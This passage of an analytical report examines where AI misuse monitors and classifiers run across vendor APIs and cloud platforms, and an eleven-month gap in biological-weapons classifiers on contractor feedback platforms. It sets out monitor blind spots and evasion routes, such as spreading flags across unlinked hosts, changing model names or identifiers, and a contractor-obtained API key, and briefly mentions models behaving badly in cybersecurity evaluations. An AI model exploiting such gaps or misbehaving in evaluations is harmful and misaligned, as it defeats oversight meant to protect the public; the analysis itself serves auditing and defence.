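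The broadest claim is in the Astra system card, where OpenAI describes a two-stage misuse monitor for "all conversations". First, fast classifiers decide whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, a second model trained to reason about safety rules decides which kind of threat, if any, the answer falls under, and blocks high-risk answers. The second model examines only flagged conversations, so the monitor can't block a high-risk answer in a conversation the classifiers miss.

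OpenAI doesn't break this claim down by endpoint. "All conversations" includes someone chatting with Astra and should include a prompt sent in a batch, but OpenAI doesn't confirm the latter. Its attack tests, like Anthropic's bug bounty, are weak evidence about where the safeguards run. Four outside firms attacked Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but they worked through a special testing API that showed them which stage had blocked each attempt.

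Safeguards can also depend on the model named in the request. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Astra's cheaper relatives, the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company adapted those safeguards to each model's capabilities. It first used classifiers on internal activity to interrupt answers with GPT-5.6 Sol and the middle model, Terra, which suggests that Luna did not have them at launch. A customer who keeps the same key and endpoint but changes the model name may therefore get different checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has its own section on safeguards, so a register also has to record the model version.

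### Holding back an answer

OpenAI has two ways to hold a streamed answer while it checks for harm. In one, if OpenAI suspects that a user may be violating its policies, it may delay the start of the stream to run additional checks, according to its guide to safety checks. Streaming begins if the answer passes. Otherwise, the request stops and the user receives no text.

The other method can interrupt an answer that has already started. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, and the system pauses the stream if that activity suggests harmful content is coming. A separate check then reads the content, and the system either blocks it or lets the stream continue. Because the pause is meant to come before the harmful passage, it could avoid the late blocks that Anthropic's researchers measured in 2025. OpenAI uses this method only for "higher risk use cases", which it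 doesn't define. For the remaining traffic, it doesn't report how much harmful text gets out before a block.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* confirms that these checks exist in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, and that a delay doesn't mean the user has broken a rule. But OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that the API's cyber safeguards differ from those in Codex, so a successful test in Codex is weak evidence about the API.

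The cyber rules also depend on a customer's retention settings. For ordinary customers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to a model once suspicious activity passes a threshold. For customers with ZDR, it does the same and also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through a stream. This is probably because nobody can read the exchange afterwards, so the system has to act immediately. At least for cyber requests, a ZDR customer may therefore face stricter blocking at the time but weaker investigation later, so a register shouldn't list ZDR as simply having less protection.

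This is hard to reconcile with the Astra system card, in which the second-stage monitor blocks high-risk answers for everyone. OpenAI may be using a lower threshold for ZDR customers, or the two documents may describe different systems. An outsider could find out by sending the same harmless probes from one project with ZDR and one without.

Under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI relaxes some of its blocks for approved defenders through an access level called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of writing proof-of-concept exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI says its trusted access programs don't remove monitoring or permit the most dangerous kinds of help. It also limits each approval to a particular user or service, project, model and product, and approval doesn't automatically include ZDR. That is narrower than Anthropic's exemptions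 were before November 2025, when one approval could cover a whole organization. A register should still give Daybreak Blue projects their own rows, because the completion rates at the two access levels are so different.

### A published coverage table for misalignment

OpenAI does publish coverage by type of request for its misalignment monitor. The monitor isn't aimed at misuse, but its documentation shows how specific a coverage claim can be. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* divides API requests into three groups:

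- Requests to the responses endpoint that preserve the conversation in one of three ways, including a persistent connection. OpenAI monitors these and can stop the conversation.
- Other requests to the responses endpoint. OpenAI monitors these and can send an alert to a customer who has set up alerts, but it doesn't stop the conversation automatically.
- Requests to the chat completions endpoint. The monitor doesn't cover these, though other safety checks still apply.

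The second group exists because these requests carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can assess each request but can't link it to the next, so it can't identify which conversation to stop. A customer who never set up alerts may not learn of a problem. If coverage requires the result to reach someone who can act, monitoring alone is not enough to count these requests as covered.

OpenAI says it left out chat completions because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. That is a sensible reason to give the endpoint lower priority. But Astra might still be able to use tools there without reasoning first. If so, the claim elsewhere in the system card that the monitor covers "all tool-using inference" is slightly too broad.

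In alerts about ZDR requests, the field that gives the reason may be empty. Alerts also have a field that records whether OpenAI paused the request, but a value of "true" means only that OpenAI registered the block, not that the work stopped. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, the agent may have finished a harmful action before the alert arrived. To find out whether a stop worked, a tester has to check what the agent did.

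### What the safety identifier adds

When many users share one company's API key, OpenAI uses a safety identifier to tell them apart. This is a string that the company's software attaches to each request to show which user it came from. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends using a hash of the username or email address, a scrambled version that is the same every time, so that OpenAI can link a person's requests without learning who the person is. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* says the identifier replaced an earlier field called "user".

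The identifier makes a large difference to enforcement. When an organization's requests repeatedly score as high risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organization's access to the model. During that week, protection has to come from blocking individual answers. Cutting off a company with a million users because of one of them is also severe, so OpenAI might reasonably hesitate. With an identifier, it can block only that user, which gives honest customers a good reason to supply one.

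OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but doesn't require them. It accepts them on the responses, chat completions, images and realtime endpoints, but an identifier sent to one doesn't carry over to the others. If an app sends an identifier with text requests but not with voice sessions, a user OpenAI has blocked in text could continue by voice. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests using a session ID, which would normally change when the visitor starts a new session.

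The scheme also relies on the customer being honest and competent. A blocked user can open a new account and get a new identifier unless the app prevents it, and OpenAI asks customers to have controls against this. If the customer is the attacker, it can invent a new identifier for every request. The identifiers also usually won't connect one person's activity across two companies' apps, because each company makes up its own strings. In those cases OpenAI has to fall back on the paying account and whatever it can infer from the requests.

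A coverage register needs to record more than whether an endpoint accepts the identifier. For each endpoint, it also needs the share of requests from shared apps that carry an identifier, and how often the strings stay the same from one visit to the next. An app that sends a new random string each time would score 100% on the first measure, but OpenAI still couldn't tell that two requests came from the same person.

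## The same model on Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds

OpenAI's retention table covers only requests to its own API. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also offer GPT-6 Astra on their clouds, each with its own retention rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps a prompt to Astra for up to 30 days only if a classifier flags it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Google Cloud logs every prompt and answer for up to 30 days. Microsoft stores prompts and answers for its human reviewers but doesn't specify how long it keeps them.

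The three platforms are Microsoft Foundry (which includes Azure OpenAI), Amazon Bedrock, and Google's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). All three sell Claude. In some cases the cloud company runs Claude, and in others Anthropic runs it while the cloud company handles logins and billing. Customers therefore can't reliably tell from the name on their bill which company holds the data.

### OpenAI's models on Azure

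Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own Azure servers. It states that customers' prompts and the models' answers are not available to OpenAI, and that the models don't interact with any service OpenAI operates. If so, OpenAI can't read suspicious exchanges on Azure, or warn or cut off the customers involved as it does on its own API. Microsoft has to do that monitoring and enforcement itself.

Microsoft has two systems for this. Its filters, which it calls guardrails, score each prompt and answer for harmful content while the server is handling it, and block content above a set severity. Its abuse monitoring looks for repeated misuse. Microsoft describes the monitoring as a series of steps:

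1. Classifiers look for harmful text and images and assign a severity level.
2. Software scores the customer's pattern of use. Frequent or severe harmful content raises the score, as do repeated jailbreak attempts, because they suggest intent.
3. An automated reviewer, such as a language model, checks a sample of the suspicious exchanges. The monitoring system doesn't store the text for this check.
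4. If the automated reviewer is not confident enough, or is unavailable, a Microsoft employee may read the exchange.
5. Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed enough abuse. Most customers get a chance to explain or fix the problem, but severe or repeated abuse can cost them their access.

Microsoft employees can open the text only with a manager's approval, and only if the system has flagged it or it belongs to a suspicious pattern. Reviewers for deployments in the European Economic Area are also located there. Microsoft's wording leaves unclear whether it stores all traffic for this process or only the suspicious part.

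This system seems best at catching customers who repeatedly make obviously harmful requests. The pattern score relies heavily on what the classifiers flag, so a patient attacker whose requests each look like routine security work would probably score low. Microsoft also doesn't say whether it links Azure accounts that belong to the same person.

Microsoft's description also doesn't mention OpenAI's own two-stage misuse monitor. OpenAI says this monitor covers "all conversations" with Astra, which may include those on Azure, or Microsoft may rely on its own filters instead. Until one of the companies clarifies this, a coverage register should list OpenAI's monitor on Azure as unconfirmed.

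### Switching off the filters and the monitoring

All Azure customers can adjust how severe content must be before the filters block it. Microsoft's limited access rules require customers to get approval before turning the filters partly or fully off. Customers need a separate approval, through a different form, to stop Microsoft from storing text and having people review it. Microsoft calls this setting modified abuse monitoring, the same name OpenAI uses for its own version.

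Customers and partners can apply for either only if they have a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible program. Microsoft also has other requirements, and may set stricter ones for turning off monitoring on advanced models. A novice with a new account and a credit card is unlikely to qualify, but the approvals carry the same risks from insiders and stolen keys as Anthropic's exemptions.

Because the approvals are separate, the same model can run on Azure with four combinations of protection.

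| | Standard monitoring | Modified monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Filters on** | Filters block harmful content; software and staff can review it | Filters block harmful content; only software can review it |
| **Filters off** | No blocking by the filters; software and staff can review | No blocking by the filters; only software can review |

Customers with both approvals make it hardest for a developer to claim full coverage. The remaining protections are the model's own refusals, an automated review that Microsoft says "may" still take place, and the threat of suspension. Microsoft doesn't disclose how many customers have both approvals. It also doesn't say whether the classifiers keep scoring once the filters are off, a question that Anthropic's exemptions also raise. If the classifiers stop, the monitoring loses one of its main sources of information.

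Under modified monitoring, software can examine text as it passes through, but Microsoft keeps no copy for its reviewers. If the software detects signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to accept human review again, which would reduce the risk of further limits. This gives Microsoft some leverage, but it has to act without being able to read the flagged text.

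Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, but it gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy is lost. By default, people can settle the cases in which the automated reviewer is unsure. Without them, Microsoft has to either act on a doubtful result, which may punish an honest customer such as a hospital, or ignore it, which may leave an attacker with access.

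Customers can check whether storage for abuse monitoring is off by looking in the Azure portal for the property "ContentLogging", which is "false" when storage is off. When storage is on, the property doesn't appear, so an auditor who searches for "true" will find nothing. The check applies to one customer's subscription and doesn't cover the filters. OpenAI can't use it to count how many Azure customers have turned off storage.

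### Claude on Azure

In Microsoft Foundry, by contrast, Anthropic operates the Claude service and processes the data, while Microsoft handles login and billing and provides the address that customers' software calls. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options. With "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic runs Claude on Microsoft's infrastructure and stores any retained content there, including content its safety systems have flagged for its reviewers. With "Hosted on Anthropic", it runs Claude on its own infrastructure. Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, are available only with the Anthropic-hosted option.

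Even when Azure hosts the content, classifier scores and account identifiers go to Anthropic's systems. Microsoft also gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and usage volume. Anthropic therefore has a reasonable chance of recognizing that a Foundry customer also has an account on its own API, though neither company confirms that Anthropic links accounts this way.

Anthropic's role on Azure may also explain why its February 2026 Risk Report didn't mention Azure among the platforms that received its test prompts. As late as April, Microsoft described Claude in Foundry as a service that Anthropic hosted and managed, so requests from Foundry may have gone to the same servers as Anthropic's other traffic. The Azure-hosted option, which was generally available by July, runs on different machines, so that explanation doesn't apply to it and it needs its own tests.

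Some other developers' models in Foundry work more like Azure OpenAI. Microsoft hosts them, processes the prompts and answers, and doesn't share them with the developer. A register with a single row for "Foundry" would therefore mix routes where the developer can read flagged content with routes where it can't.

### Two routes to Claude on Amazon's cloud

AWS runs Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS puts each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer can't enter. Anthropic's test prompts are evidence that its classifiers block requests on Bedrock. AWS mentions traffic flagged by classifiers but doesn't say whether those classifiers are Anthropic's or its own.

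AWS runs its own detection of child sexual abuse images on Bedrock, and may block a request when it finds one and report it to the authorities. This may make up for the limits of Anthropic's image matching.

AWS retains no text from Claude Opus 4.8, but it keeps all prompts and answers from Fable for up to 30 days because Anthropic requires this for its covered models. Software searches the stored text for abuse, and AWS staff can review it. AWS's abuse-detection rules limit human review to flagged traffic, but its *Data retention* document allows review of any request to Fable. Under both documents, AWS does not share the content with Anthropic.

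Customers control retention through a setting with four main values, from least to most permissive:

none < default < aws_review < provider_data_share

AWS uses the project's setting if there is one, otherwise the account's setting for that region, and otherwise the model's default. Each model has a minimum setting. Fable's is "aws_review", so a customer whose setting is "none" or "default" normally gets an error, though AWS can approve exceptions in coordination with the developer. This is a good design because a customer can't get Fable without the required monitoring just by leaving the setting unchanged.

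The setting only permits AWS to retain traffic, though. If a customer chooses "aws_review" for a project that uses both Fable and Opus 4.8, AWS retains the Fable traffic but nothing from Opus. An auditor who looked only at the project's setting would think AWS could review all of the project's traffic. Some customers also let AWS send requests to whichever region has room. AWS then stores the text in the region that processed it, which could spread one project's history over several regions. AWS doesn't explain whether its abuse detection combines that history.

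These arrangements have already changed once, so a register filled in correctly in June 2026 would have listed the wrong reviewer by September. When Anthropic released Fable 5 that June, AWS required customers to let it share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. Three days later AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw access, citing a US export control directive, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports. By the time Fable 5.1 arrived on September 1, customers had to choose "aws_review" instead, according to Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The old "provider_data_share" setting still exists, but AWS no longer shares anything under it.

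AWS customers can also buy Claude through a separate product, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares with Bedrock. Customers sign in and pay through AWS, but Anthropic runs the service and processes the data under the same retention policy as its own API. For Fable, Anthropic keeps the text for 30 days and does the review itself.

Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS can both run in Amazon's data centers, so the location of the machines doesn't explain the difference. For Claude Platform on AWS workspaces created since September 18, 2026, Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure to run Claude and store the content. AWS holds a Fable customer's text on Bedrock, while Anthropic holds it on Claude Platform on AWS.

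Anthropic notes that customers can use both products and switch if one fails. This is a sensible precaution for an honest company, but it can split one project's requests between logs held by two companies. Signing up for Claude Platform on AWS also creates a new Anthropic organization, even if the customer already has one. Unless Anthropic links the two organizations, its own records may list one company as two unrelated customers.

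### Google's three sets of rules

Google Cloud applies different monitoring rules to three groups of models:

- **Ordinary Google models.** Google logs prompts only if its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigating. It keeps them for up to 90 days, and its staff may read them.
- **"Google Frontier Models".** The only model in this group is Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days, storing them inside the customer's own environment.
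- **"Advanced AI" from other developers.** This group includes all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google logs every prompt and answer for up to 30 days. Automated tools search the logs, and Google's staff may read flagged prompts, contact the customer and suspend access.

Monitoring also depends on the customer's contract. Companies that signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement, instead of accepting Google's online terms, are exempt by default from prompt logging for ordinary Google models and from human review for Argon. On Azure, customers have to apply for such an exemption. The automatic exemption is odd for Argon because, judging by its name, it seems to allow more cybersecurity work than the standard model.

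Some models fall between these groups. Claude Opus 5.5 counts as Advanced AI only when a customer turns on a setting for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Google's heading for its ordinary rules refers to Google's own models, so it is unclear which logging rules, if any, apply to an everyday prompt to Opus 5.5. The version Google Cloud published in August did not have that heading.

Google also wrote in August that it used automated tools to search the Advanced AI logs, but it now writes that "Google and Model Providers" do so. Google requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that retained data "stays in GCP", Google's cloud.

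Both statements would be true if Anthropic's tools search the text while it remains in Google's storage. Neither company confirms this or says whether Anthropic's reviewers can read the text or receive only the results. If they can read it, Anthropic can investigate misuse of Fable 5 on Google in a way it can't on Bedrock.

### Who holds the content and who can act

In the table below, "not stated" marks a question that the companies' documentation on data handling and abuse monitoring leaves open.

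| Route | Who runs the classifiers | Who stores content, and for how long | Who reviews flags | Who can suspend the customer | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models on Azure, standard monitoring | Microsoft | Microsoft; period not stated | Microsoft's software, then its staff | Microsoft | No content; flags not stated |
| GPT models on Azure, modified monitoring | Microsoft | No storage for abuse monitoring | Microsoft's software | Microsoft | No content; flags not stated |
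| GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock | Not stated | AWS; flagged traffic for up to 30 days | AWS's software; staff not stated | AWS | No content; flags not stated |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | Not stated | AWS; all traffic for up to 30 days | AWS's software and staff | AWS | No content; flags not stated |
| Claude Fable on Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic; 30 days | Anthropic | Not stated | Content and flags |
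| Claude Fable in Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic; 30 days | Anthropic | Not stated | Content, flags and customer contact details |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google | Google and Anthropic for stored text; real-time classifiers not stated | Google; up to 30 days | Google's staff; Anthropic's role not stated | Google | Shared data, in a form not stated |

Anthropic can presumably suspend customers where it runs the service itself. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS, for example, must accept Anthropic's Usage Policy. The more serious unknowns are in the last column, because most of these documents cover what happens to customers' text but don't mention whether the developer learns that a classifier flagged anything.

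### What a developer can't see

Anthropic trained the classifier that runs on Bedrock, and it can check that the classifier works there by sending a test prompt and watching for a block. But it may not know what the classifier finds in customers' exchanges, because AWS holds the text of those that trigger it. AWS doesn't say whether it tells Anthropic how many exchanges the classifier flagged, what they concerned or which customers sent them.

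In 2024, AWS said it might share anonymized classifier metrics with developers. Its current rules don't mention this. Such metrics would help Anthropic notice that a classifier had failed, but not that the same person was using several accounts.

Coverage on Bedrock can still be above zero, because AWS can act on a flag itself. AWS may even be better placed to do so than Anthropic, because it knows who pays the bill and can cut off all of that customer's access to Bedrock. But Anthropic would need AWS's records to calculate the coverage, and OpenAI would need Microsoft's to do the same on Azure.

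Separate logs also make it easier to stay below the level that triggers an investigation. Suppose AWS, Google and Anthropic each investigate any account with five flags in a month. An attacker with an account on Bedrock, another on Google and a third on Anthropic's API could get four flags on each. That makes 12 flags in total, more than twice the threshold, and nobody investigates. With *h* hosts that don't share flags and a threshold of *T*, the attacker can collect

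h × (T − 1)

flags before anyone looks. Real systems also weigh severity, so one very alarming request could be enough. The weakness is greatest for projects made up of mildly suspicious requests, which are also the ones that most need cross-request detection. Even if AWS does ban the attacker, its documentation doesn't mention telling Anthropic or Google, so the other two accounts may stay open.

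Anthropic also needs examples of successful attacks to repair its classifiers. In its 2025 safeguards report, it planned to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days. If an AWS reviewer finds a new jailbreak in a customer's text, AWS can't pass on that text under its current rules. It could describe the technique or write a fresh example, though its documentation mentions no such process. This matters less for a jailbreak that spreads publicly, because Anthropic will probably see it on its own API too. It is much harder for Anthropic to learn from a jailbreak that an attacker keeps private and uses only on Bedrock.

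### Why customers want the separation

Cloud companies withhold this data from developers because their customers ask them to. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued after the June launch that Bedrock's whole value was its neutral position between customers and developers. He wrote that without this neutrality, Bedrock is "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

The InfoQ report on Bedrock describes the practical problems. A customer with health data said their organization had the contract US law requires for sharing patient records with AWS, but had no such contract with Anthropic. Other companies would have had to revise their privacy agreements and list Anthropic among the firms that handle their data. European customers worried that US authorities could demand the text from Anthropic.

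They have similar concerns about Azure. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that, according to a person working with a large Dutch bank, the bank doesn't allow Claude through Foundry. Another person said that OpenAI's models were much easier to get approved in German companies because Microsoft runs them. These are comments from individuals, so they don't show how common such refusals are. Microsoft also seems to have had doubts. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reports that the company limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed Anthropic's retention policy.

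The customers' objection is reasonable, because every additional company that holds a bank's prompts is another that hackers can break into or a court can order to hand them over. Forcing customers to share prompts could also reduce monitoring by leading some to reject the new terms for Fable. InfoQ described the alternative in June as staying on Opus 4.8, from which AWS retains nothing.

Confidentiality is a much better reason to withhold text than to withhold every result. On Azure-hosted Claude, Anthropic already stores classifier scores separately from the prompts that produced them. AWS could give Anthropic a daily count of flags by subject, without names or text. This count would reveal far less than scores tied to a named customer, which could show that someone at a particular company had asked about pathogens. If the count suddenly fell to zero, Anthropic would know to check whether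 its classifier on Bedrock was still running.

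## Eleven months without classifiers on Anthropic's feedback platforms

Anthropic hires contractors through outside vendors to talk to Claude and rate its answers, and uses the ratings to train later models. In its second *Risk Report*, published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on any traffic through the platforms these contractors used from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model instead of only rating a fixed set of answers, so the platforms were about as useful to someone seeking dangerous information as an ordinary Claude app with the classifiers switched off.

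In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic listed manual vetting of exempt users among its protections. The contractors were in effect exempt too, by accident. There were about five times as many of them as exempt users at the life sciences company, and only the vendors had vetted them. Many vendors could not screen out even "CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic's term for individuals or small groups with limited resources who seek known types of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have gotten a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

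To use this route, an attacker mainly had to apply for a job as a contractor. They also had to know that the classifiers were off. That would have been hard to learn from outside, but a contractor could have found out by asking a few questions about pathogens and seeing that the answers weren't blocked.

### A flag meant for internal use

The cause was a flag on the contractors' requests that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. A flag is a setting that controls how the server handles a request. On an ordinary route, a high classifier score blocks the answer and creates a record that reviewers can find later. This flag turned off both the blocking and the recording.

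Even if the classifiers still calculated scores in the background, nobody who could act on those scores received them, so coverage was zero.

The gap probably stayed open for so long more because the records were lost than because the blocks were. If the flag had turned off only the blocking, alerts about biology would have kept arriving, at least from contractors whose job was to ask harmful questions, and a reviewer might well have asked why those answers had gone through. With the records gone too, the platforms produced no alerts, just as platforms with no misuse would. Comparing their alert rate with those of other routes could have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought of the feedback platforms as a route.

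Anthropic could have justified turning the classifiers off for some of this work. A contractor can't rate an answer that a classifier has cut off, and a red-teamer testing the model's own refusals needs to see how it responds without classifiers. It would have been much harder to justify exempting all contractor traffic with no record of what the classifiers would have caught.

Anthropic's automated comparison tests were unlikely to find the problem because they checked only services that customers use. Even a test on the right servers could have missed it, because the classifier would have blocked a tester's request that lacked the internal flag, while the same request from a contractor went through. Testing this route required sending the request with a contractor's login, through the contractor's software.

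On August 31, Anthropic said it was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The feedback platforms had a related problem, because outsiders received settings meant for insiders.

### What the transcript review can rule out

Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the contractors' transcripts. Under zero data retention, it would have had almost nothing to search. Anthropic prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to flag harmful biological content in every message that people had sent during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

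| Where the flagged transcripts came from | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could help either legitimate research or a weapons project.

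This is fairly good evidence against open, persistent misuse. Sonnet 5 went through all the messages instead of a sample, and a weapons project would have given it many chances to notice something. Suppose it could catch only one harmful request in twenty. If a contractor made 60 such requests, the chance of at least one flag would still be

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

But this calculation assumes that each request's chance of getting caught is independent of the others. A person who finds a way to make one harmful question look like ordinary research will probably use it again, so Sonnet 5 could miss all 60 requests for the same reason. The review is therefore much weaker evidence that there was no one like that.

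Sonnet 5 also searched only what people typed, while Anthropic's production classifiers score Claude's answers too. A harmless-looking question can get a dangerous answer, especially late in a long conversation. Some disguises would still have shown up in the typed text, because a user who wants Claude to call chemicals by false names has to type that instruction. Anthropic could measure how much the search missed by hiding known harmful conversations among the transcripts and counting how many Sonnet 5 flagged. The Next Web's account doesn't include such a figure.

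Misuse is hard to rule out in the red-teaming transcripts because a red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous information, so a malicious one would look much like an honest one. Anthropic itself gave red-teaming as an example of a job that an attacker could probably have gotten. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, compared with all 62 from other contractors.

Finding no real misuse in a sample of 30 transcripts doesn't rule out a substantial amount in the rest. If 34 of the 378 transcripts, or 9%, had involved real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. There is no particular reason to think the true number was close to 34, but reading the other 348 would have been a small job for a company investigating 133 million exchanges. It would have helped even more to check whether any red-teamer had gone beyond the assigned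 task or kept returning to the same weapon, because a single transcript can't show either.

The review also came too late to prevent any misuse. If a contractor had gotten dangerous help in May 2025, Anthropic would not have had a chance to notice until almost a year later.

### Why Anthropic thinks harm was very unlikely

Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, citing the review and the fact that the contractors' conversations were mostly short. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary on the company's report, the length matters because Anthropic still assumes, as it did in 2025, that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes weeks of repeated interaction.

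But conversation length is a poor measure of how much help one person received. The platforms' figures work out to an average of about 2,660 exchanges per person, or roughly eight a day. A contractor could have gotten dozens of answers from dozens of short conversations, pasting in earlier answers as needed. The average also doesn't show how much use varied between people, some of whom may have worked on the platforms for a week and others for the full eleven months. A count of each contractor's exchanges about biology would be more informative.

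In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that sustained use is probably more dangerous than a single conversation, but argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, so one good answer could make a large difference.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose every step of a project has to succeed, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past one difficult step without help and a 95% chance with a detailed answer. That answer makes the whole project 9.5 times as likely to succeed, however many other steps there are. This mostly applies to people who can already do the rest of the work. A novice would get stuck at many steps and need many answers, so Anthropic's reasoning fits the novices in its threat model better than it fits a trained biologist who takes a job with a vendor.

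Mowshowitz notes that very few people want to cause a pandemic, and it would be quite a coincidence if one of them had joined a vendor and discovered the gap. That may be the best reason to think that nothing terrible happened. He accepts Anthropic's overall rating of biological risk as reasonable for now, but complains that mistakes like this one last a long time and affect an enormous amount of traffic before anyone notices. The cybersecurity blog similarly concludes that the gap was "not a minor incident regardless of outcome".

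The chance of harm grows the longer the gap lasts. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, risk crossed the threshold after three months, far sooner than eleven. But the simulation used example numbers and modeled a public product, so it doesn't show how long a contractor platform can safely go without classifiers.

### The contractors' API key and a bug on one surface

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip about another failure on the feedback platforms. A few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which they used to access models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which the company had released only to a limited number of organizations.

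The access path stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day. The contractors did not get the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or any customer data, and they did not breach Anthropic's core networks.

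Anthropic responded quickly, in ninety minutes, but it had been unaware of the problem for several weeks before that. The incident also shows how a route without classifiers can make an ordinary security flaw worse. Someone who uses a stolen key on a route with classifiers still has to get past them, but here the flaw gave the contractors access to the model with no classifiers to block them.

The press reported something similar at the time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on April 21, described a handful of people in a private online forum who had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor evaluating Anthropic's models. They then located the model using details from a data breach at Mercor,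 an AI training startup. According to Fortune (2026), the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

This may be the same incident. The month, model and vendor connection match, and Anthropic told reporters it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment. But a contractor's credentials and a guessed location are not clearly the same as a key obtained through a flaw in a data collection platform, so the two accounts can't safely be combined.

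Anthropic reviewed the logs from the API-key incident and considered the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors probably weren't working on biological weapons. He would worry more about distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output to copy its abilities. A copy could have some of the same dangerous capabilities without any of Anthropic's classifiers.

Anthropic's separate safeguard against distillation was also weakened on one deployment surface. When Claude Fable 5 uses tools, it writes short passages between tool calls. These passages reveal some of the model's reasoning, which makes them valuable to anyone trying to copy it. Anthropic therefore has a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replace passages of 50 to 500 tokens with shorter paraphrases. For a few days after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a bug made this less effective on that surface.

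A copier can collect many transcripts in a few days, even though that is far shorter than eleven months. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in the copy. Software making about 140 requests an hour would collect that many in three days. The bug weakened the paraphrasing but didn't turn it off, so a check that it was switched on might well have passed. To find the fault, someone would have had to compare the text that users received on different surfaces.

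### The corrected February rating

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". In August it revised that rating to "low", explaining that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

The August report also raised the rating for misalignment from very low to low, but Anthropic attributed that change mainly to recent incidents in which models had behaved badly during cybersecurity evaluations.

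It makes sense to raise the past rating even though the review found no misuse, because the rating describes how much danger there was at the time. In February, tens of thousands of people had access without classifiers, and the apparent lack of abuse doesn't show that this access was safe.

Anthropic also drew a broader conclusion. It wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is sound reasoning, because the gap is evidence about the process that was supposed to prevent gaps. Suppose that in February an observer thought there was a 90% chance that Anthropic's process was careful, leaving 1% of routes uncovered, and a 10% chance that it was careless, leaving 10% uncovered. For a route picked at random, the expected chance of a gap is

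0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 1.9%

The observer then checks one route and finds that it has a gap. A careless process is ten times as likely to produce that result, so the probability of carelessness rises from 10% to about 53%. The expected chance of a gap on the next route rises to

0.47 × 0.01 + 0.53 × 0.10 ≈ 5.8%

These numbers are invented, and repairs or a thorough search for similar faults would bring the chance of a gap elsewhere back down. But that chance has tripled even though the gap the observer found did no damage.

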